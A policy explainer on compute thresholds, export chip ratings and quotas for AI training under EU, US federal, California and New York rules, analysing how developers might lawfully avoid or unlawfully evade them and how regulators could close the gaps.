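# Compute quotas and reporting thresholds for AI training: how they are designed and how they are evaded

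## What computing limits measure and how firms can respond to them

Computing limits are rules that attach legal duties to the amount of computing a developer uses to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or that restrict who may obtain the hardware. Most date from the 2020s. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It has also restricted exports of chips above certain performance levels since 2022. Governments used similar rules in other fields much earlier, rationing metals in wartime, capping the production of refrigerant gases and keeping accounts of nuclear material.

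Regulators chose computing power ("compute") as their measure largely because they can observe it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Training a large model takes physical infrastructure and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can also keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and operations can be counted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and that compute rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. The paper also calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous, but both relationships are loose. The paper therefore recommends a compute threshold only as a first filter, to identify the models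 that regulators should then examine directly.

### Training, inference and hardware

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. To train it, the developer runs data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the task is to predict the next token. Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training. In post-training, they adapt the model to follow instructions or do particular kinds of work, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

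Inference is the running of the finished model to answer users' requests. One response takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that total inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the regulation of inference, every current regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

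Both activities run on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so operators connect them in a cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models, describes one such cluster. Each server held eight H100 GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia, and each rack held two servers. A pod of 192 racks contained 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in one data-centre building contained about 24,000. Meta used up to 16,000 of these to train its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B.

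Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. This is a good practical reason to limit training, since few sites in the world can do it and an authority can hope to identify them all.

### Work, speed and chip ratings

Computing rules use three measures that are often confused. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run, so it measures an amount of work. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to how fast it goes.

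Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. After a week at that speed, it has performed 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. After ten weeks, the total is ten times as large, but the speed is the same. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The third measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the rating that American export rules give to a chip. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the Bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

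TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the calculation A × B + C, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts this calculation as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. A chip can typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that difference. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the main American limit, with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. BIS disregards the speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

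NVIDIA lists the peak speed of the H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying either figure by its bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is just over the limit. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. Like FLOP/s, TPP is a rate. An official can use it to determine a chip's theoretical peak performance, but not what its owner does with the chip or for how long.

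### Estimating the compute of a training run

Developers usually calculate training compute from the design of the model. The standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies to a series of published models, is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

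Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the European threshold.

Converting a FLOP count into chips and training time requires knowing how fast chips run in practice. The H100's peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Meta got between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP/s from each GPU, a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million GPU-hours. That is about 29 days on 10,000 chips. At the same rate, training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips would take a little under ten weeks without interruptions.

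An inspector can calculate the number of operations from chip-hours. Heim and Koessler describe compute as externally verifiable because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can check a declared figure without seeing the model or its data. But Ansari notes that billing records cover only one provider's business, and that a developer that owns its data centre has no provider to check its figure.

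It is also debatable which compute to include in the total. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and fine-tuning, whereas the European rules count more broadly. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training because, in their 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. But they also accept that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a stage that adds little to the total may still add a good deal to what the model can do.

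The choice of N can matter even more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and *UberWeb* counts only those active parameters. For Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, it estimates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The lower figure is sounder because inactive parameters do no arithmetic. Still, a regulator that doesn't specify the method should expect firms to pick the one that suits them.

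### Thresholds, licences and quotas

A reporting threshold is a level of compute above which a developer must notify an authority or accept further duties, but does not need permission to go ahead. To apply the threshold, the authority has to know the total compute used in a training run and who carried it out, and the firm holds most of that information. Ansari reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that developers supplied themselves. None had an independent technical way to check the figures or find out whether a firm had disclosed all its relevant runs.

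Under a licence requirement, a transaction is unlawful until an authority approves it. Before deciding, the authority needs to know the chip's rating, destination, eventual user and intended use. American applicants who want to export AI chips must submit a purchase order and the aggregate TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade-law website, checked in August 2026. Ansari observes that export controls also rely on someone being able to verify how a chip is used after its sale and to notice if it moves on through a third country. Both tasks are harder than collecting facts before the sale, and the controls themselves provide no means of doing them.

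An allocation quota is a fixed amount or share of a scarce resource that a country, firm or project may receive. To enforce one, the authority needs a running total for every recipient and a rule for deciding when two companies count as one recipient. For example, in early 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year to a single final recipient without an individual licence. At the H100's rating, that is about 1,700 chips. A recipient that ran all of them at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 170 days. A hardware quota therefore slows a large training run but does not cap its size, so an authority that wants to limit size also needs a limit in FLOP.

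### The incentive at a threshold

A reporting threshold imposes all its duties at once. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer that increases a training run from 0.99 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP goes from having none of these duties to having all of them. A firm slightly above the threshold therefore gains by moving below it whenever the duties would cost more than the compute it gives up is worth.

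To see how far the effect reaches, suppose, with invented numbers, that the duties cost $5 million per model regardless of its size, and that each additional 10^24 FLOP beyond the threshold is worth $2 million to the firm after computing costs.

| Planned run (invented) | Value lost by stopping at 10^25 FLOP | Cost of the duties | Better choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $2 million | $5 million | Stop at the line |
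| 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | $5 million | $5 million | No difference |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | $5 million | Train as planned and report |

With these numbers, every firm that planned a run between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would trim it. The authority would see many models just under the threshold and hardly any just over it. If the duties cost $10 million, the gap would extend to 1.5 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million, though at their assumed price of $1.80 per H100-hour, the 7 million GPU-hours calculated above would cost about $12.5 million. On either figure, duties of a few million dollars would be a large added expense for a firm near the threshold and a very small one for a firm with a run a hundred times larger.

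Heim and Koessler think compute limits are hard to circumvent in a way that defeats their purpose, because a developer that trims its training run will generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. This is convincing for the first firm in the table, which gives up 9 percent of its compute and produces a slightly weaker model.

But the argument holds only for a given training method, as they acknowledge, and methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even if it fell only by a factor of 3, the firm that planned 3 × 10^25 FLOP could wait a year, train at the threshold and reach the same ability. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress and distinguish it from active circumvention. That distinction is fair to the firm, but it does little to help an authority that set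 its threshold to catch models of a certain ability. Barnett writes that the whole approach depends on models trainable below the threshold staying harmless.

Licences and quotas create a different incentive from thresholds, because a firm cannot avoid them with a small adjustment. A buyer who cannot get a licence can't legally buy any chips, and a buyer who has used up its quota can't legally buy more. The reward for evading the rule is the amount such a buyer would pay above the market price. Every extra chip brings this reward, and intermediaries can earn a share of it.

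### Five responses, lawful and unlawful

Firms and traders that want to escape a limit have five broad responses open to them.

*Splitting* means dividing one activity among entities, sites or periods so that each part stays below the limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls dividing a training run among several cloud companies "compute structuring", and warns that it will be difficult to detect unless the companies share information. The usual response is an aggregation rule, under which the authority adds up activity across related entities, sites, runs or transactions and compares the total with the limit.

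*Reclassification* means describing an activity or item as belonging to a category with lighter rules or none. The rules' definitions create the opportunity. For instance, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, some chips with a TPP below 4,800 are controlled only if their maker designed or marketed them for data centres, so the way the maker presents a chip can affect whether it is controlled.

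*Diversion* occurs when a controlled item, or the use of it, reaches someone who was not meant to have it. The item and its paperwork may be in order when it leaves the exporter, so diversion is mainly a problem for licences and quotas and hardly arises with reporting thresholds.

In a *redesign to fit the limit*, the firm changes the product so that it actually falls within the limit. A chip maker can lower a chip's rating. A model developer can seek improvements in ability that the training compute count does not capture, and *Beyond Training* lists four general methods from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute at inference. Developers also use such methods for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta, for example, used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models during post-training. By the 6ND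 estimate, pre-training the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European threshold, although the model that helped improve it was well over. A regulator looking only at the compute figure could not tell whether a firm had redesigned a product to escape a rule or to save money.

A firm's crudest response is to *report a false figure or file nothing* and rely on the authority being unable to check.

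The responses listed above can be lawful avoidance or unlawful evasion. A firm avoids a rule by arranging its real affairs so that the rule does not apply, and evades a rule by breaking it or hiding the facts when it does apply. A useful test is whether the arrangement would still be allowed if the authority knew everything about it. Redesign normally passes this test, and a false report never does. Splitting may be lawful where there is no aggregation rule, and unlawful where there is one and the firm conceals that the parts belong together. Whether reclassification is lawful depends on whether the description is true. Diversion is usually evasion, because it tends to require breaching licence terms or lying about the final user, but a foreign firm that rents computing time on chips it could not buy may be breaking no rule.

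A regulator can change what a limit covers by rewriting the rule. BIS published its first definition of controlled AI chips in October 2022 and replaced the original performance criteria a year later (Federal Register, 2023). Before the change, an exporter could lawfully ship a chip that fell outside the first definition to a restricted destination without a licence. After it, the same shipment would have been a violation if the chip met the new criteria.

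## American reporting rules for training above 10^26 operations

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold into American law on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, but California and New York have since put the same number in their own statutes. These rules differ in what they count and in the duties they impose, so the ways to evade them also differ.

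### The 2023 executive order

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected them, disclose who held the model weights (the trained parameters), and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

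Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations; and
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

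The rules counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching number formats. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because models of DNA and proteins can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

The cluster test measured speed, and its threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. At the 8-bit rate it equals about half as many, and the order did not specify which rate to use. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The test therefore covered clusters that could complete a reportable run in about a month, whether or not the owner had started one. But it counted only chips at a single site, so a company could avoid reporting by splitting its chips among several. A company with 40,000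 H100s at each of three sites would have had no cluster to report at either rate.

A separate part of the order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to obtain similar reports from their foreign resellers. Only this part of section 4.2 would have required someone other than the developer to report a training run. But the interim definition covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and also ran on a cluster meeting the single-site test, so a customer that spread the work over several sites could have fallen outside it.

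### The Defense Production Act and the BIS proposal

The order's reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose powers to allocate materials grew out of wartime rationing. The act also allows the President to require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. In September 2024, BIS argued in the Federal Register (2024) that the act covered AI because makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know which companies could supply such models, how reliable the models were, and how well their developers protected them. This is a reasonable basis for collecting information but would be a much weaker one for stopping a training run, which the order gave Commerce no power to do.

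In January 2024, BIS had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it identified. It now proposed a regular procedure in which a company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After reporting once, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

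BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. At the 2024 prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million in chip rental. A developer would not shrink such a run to avoid the paperwork, but it might do so to keep its plans and test results private. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive.

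The proposal improved several of the order's definitions. It dropped the single-site condition and adopted the TPP formula's rules for counting operations and treating skipped zeros. Its definition of training expressly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores or preferences attached to its outputs. But BIS also raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with slower connections.

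The order counted the operations used to train a model, whereas BIS's proposal counted those in a "training run". Suppose a developer used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and another 0.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning six months later. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would do so alone. BIS defined a run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", and a lawyer could argue that the two stages were one process or two. The proposal also had no rule for combining the operations of related companies. It covered the foreign branches of American firms, but apparently not subsidiaries organised under foreign law.

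BIS never had to settle these questions, because Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which lists Order 14110 among its revocations. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains both that order and a letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House confirming the revocation. The OECD (2026), in its database of national AI policies, mistakenly credits Executive Order 14179, which came three days later and directed officials to review the actions taken under Order 14110. The text of Order 14179 in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* refers to Order 14110 as already "revoked".

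### From a cost test to a revenue test

California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, which would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Any fixed compute threshold starts to cover universities and small firms as better chips make training cheaper. The cost condition addressed this weakness. In 2024 the two conditions nearly coincided, at a price of about $125 million for 10^26 operations. If the price halved, a run of that size would cost about $62 million and no longer be covered, and the effective threshold would rise to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations without any amendment to the law. The drawback is that cheaper training does not make a model safer. Newsom raised a related objection, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and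 most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

After the veto, a working group appointed at Newsom's request published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. The group considered compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but advised combining it with other measures and keeping thresholds easy to update. It was sceptical of generic thresholds based on the size of the developer. The legislature took only part of this advice. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the cost of the training run with the developer's revenue.

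The text of SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), specifies what counts toward the compute total, which BIS had left open. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold.

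A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Most of the obligations fall on large developers alone, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and report serious incidents.

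According to Pozza, Scott and White, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments to it in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test identical to California's, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

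| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for large developers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

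Only the California Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. New York's Attorney General can also seek penalties, but the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can therefore clarify a vague definition itself. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

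### How the state laws could be avoided

A company cannot avoid the revenue test by splitting its business among affiliates. If a technology group with $5 billion in revenue puts its AI work into a new subsidiary with no income, the subsidiary is still a large developer because the group's revenue counts. Affiliation depends on control, so an investor that supplies most of a laboratory's money without controlling it is not an affiliate, and its revenue does not count.

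SB 53 counts affiliates together for revenue but not for compute. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If one affiliate pre-trained a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tuned it with 0.2 × 10^26, the model's total would exceed the 10^26 threshold, but neither company would have used that much itself. A court might treat the two as one developer. The companies could reply that the legislature would have included affiliates' compute if it had meant to, as it did with revenue. The wording has the legitimate purpose of sparing a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model. The legislature could keep that protection and close the gap by counting the compute of a developer "together with its affiliates".

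Staying below the revenue line is easier, and it is lawful. A start-up can raise several billion dollars from investors and spend $125 million on a training run while having no revenue. It would have only the basic duties under California law, and would face no civil penalty for ignoring them, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A company that crosses the line has until the next calendar year before the heavier duties begin. Revenue is a convenient measure because accountants and tax authorities already check it, but it is a poor guide to danger. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, but it left the problem to later legislation.

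The most serious weakness is that some training goes unreported. SB 53 does not require a developer to state how much compute it used. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A company that privately estimates its total at 0.95 × 10^26 operations files nothing, so the state has no figure to check. Developers also have to file the basic report only when they make a model available to third parties, so a small developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to report to the state unless there is a serious incident.

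Outsiders could sometimes detect a false claim from cloud billing records, or from the 6ND formula if the developer chose to publish its parameter and token counts. Employees are the best-placed witnesses, but SB 53's special protections for those who report a violation cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. The engineers who run the training cluster would know the real total, but they may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

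Even if California caught a developer violating the law, the penalty would be small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 1 percent of the cost of a 10^26-operation run and at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, but the legislature would have done better to settle that question before choosing the definition.

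### What cash reporting suggests

American banking law has dealt with split transactions for decades. A bank must file a report with the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. It must add together the transactions it knows were made by or for the same person on the same business day, so two deposits of $6,000 require a report. A customer could still avoid the report by depositing $9,000 every day for a week, so Congress made it a separate offence, known as structuring, to break up transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the money is legal.

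The prosecution must prove that the customer meant to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. The system produces roughly 20 million cash reports a year, most of them presumably about ordinary business. The threshold has been $10,000 since the 1970s, so inflation has extended it to smaller real sums. Similarly, as chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers less expensive training runs.

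For a similar offence in computing, a prosecutor would have to prove that the separate pieces of training contributed to the same model, that together they exceeded 10^26 operations, and that the developer divided them to avoid reporting. The first two could be proved mainly from records. If a second company started from weights that the first company produced, for example, the files and logs should show it. Purpose is much harder to prove, because developers also train in stages, use several sites and share work with partners for ordinary engineering reasons. A prosecutor would probably need internal messages showing that the developer intended to avoid reporting.

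An aggregation rule avoids this difficulty because it makes the total reportable whatever the motive. It also would not produce many reports, since it would cover perhaps 15 companies. But the cash rule works largely because a bank sees the deposits and has its own duty to report them. SB 53 places no such duty on cloud companies, and a developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report its use. A compute-structuring offence would help against a developer that hides the links between its affiliates, but legislators should write the aggregation rule and the third-party reporting duty first.

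### Capability tests in place of a compute line

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains no compute threshold. Instead, it gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks (standardised tests) of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

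All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Trump had postponed signing a broader draft in May, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes the order as this administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

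No federal statute has replaced Order 14110. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified only proposals, including a bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft on security testing. A federal statute could displace the state rules, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

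There is a good case for testing capability directly, because a developer can improve a model through distillation (training on another model's outputs) without adding much to its own compute total. A benchmark would detect the improvement however the developer achieved it. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder to train a model to do well, or badly, on its particular questions.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer planning a run can calculate its compute in advance but cannot know whether the finished model will cross the threshold. Outsiders cannot check whether the agency set it sensibly or applied it equally to rival firms. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order on these general grounds, but accepts that few people would object to its cybersecurity measures in isolation. The benchmarks cover only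 cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the danger behind the old 10^23 threshold, would not by itself make a model qualify.

The Congressional Research Service identifies further gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may conclude from this that cooperation is less voluntary than the order suggests, or that showing the government a powerful model is risky.

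An agency can test only a model it knows about and can access, and under Order 14409 it has to wait for the developer to volunteer. Benchmarks would therefore work better as a second step, after a compute threshold has served as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, than as a replacement for the threshold.

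## The European Union's 10^25 threshold and its counting rules

The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. It applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and unlike the California and New York laws, it has no revenue test. A developer above the threshold must also tell the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, how much compute it used.

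### The presumption and the right to rebut it

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measuring capabilities requires a finished model and agreed tests, so the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

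The company that places such a model on the market under its own name, called its "provider", must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers of all general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Most must also keep technical documentation.

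Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) call for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider calculated it. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

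A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, since reducing risk is one of the provider's duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the case and, if it agrees, end on the day it tells the provider.

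This route should become easier over time for models near the threshold. "Most advanced" is a relative standard, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP will look less like one of the most advanced as rivals train larger models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. A firm that trims its run to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP and still produces a leading model could face the same duties as one above the threshold, so staying just below it gives a firm less protection in Europe than in California. But such a firm does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission would need to learn about the model in some other way.

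### The lower line at 10^23

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks, which a company cannot easily check. The Commission therefore offers an indicator, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is typical for a model with about a billion parameters, a size mentioned in the Act's recitals. Its eight example models ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

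Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its original examples, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The indicator still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

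The indicator is not conclusive. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be. This leaves firms some room to reclassify their models. The Commission's examples of narrow models are clear cases, such as models for chess, weather and music. It gives no example of a language model sold for one trade, such as law, but capable of much else.

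### Which compute counts

For the 10^25 threshold, a provider must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model) that is not public. Discarded samples count too, so a provider that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

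Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An older model with 400 billion parameters generated ten trillion tokens for the training data, and the developer kept one trillion of them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all ten trillion took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.43 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. If only the tokens it kept counted, the total would be 7.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

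The developer could also get below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public material. That is a good reason to exempt text that strangers put online, but a developer knows which data it generated. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) anticipated this problem in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would exempt free public resources in general, but suggest that regulators count those the developer itself released shortly before starting work on the model, for example within six months. The Commission made no such exception. Publishing the data would give it to rivals, though, which may deter some firms.

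Under the Commission's rule, a developer that merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, must include the compute that produced them, so it can't remove a base model from the total by releasing it publicly first. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a looser rule in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study released by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025). A developer that combines whole models into a mixture-of-experts would count only the largest. Ten models of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 0.9 × 10^25 rather than 9 × 10^25. The researchers conceded that a developer could hide compute this way, but had seen no evidence of it. The Commission's rule is safer, although it doesn't specify whether to count a base shared by several models once or several times.

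The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming because they do not make a model more capable. It also excludes exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data, which improve a model only through what the staff learn from them. By this reasoning, an abandoned training run does not count unless the developer reuses its weights or outputs.

The most important exclusion is for distillation, where a developer does not have to count the compute that trained the "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. In the example above, if the older model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, none of that would count toward the new model's total. Casper and colleagues had called this the "distillation loophole" and supported the Commission's draft rule that counted parent models, but the final guidelines dropped it.

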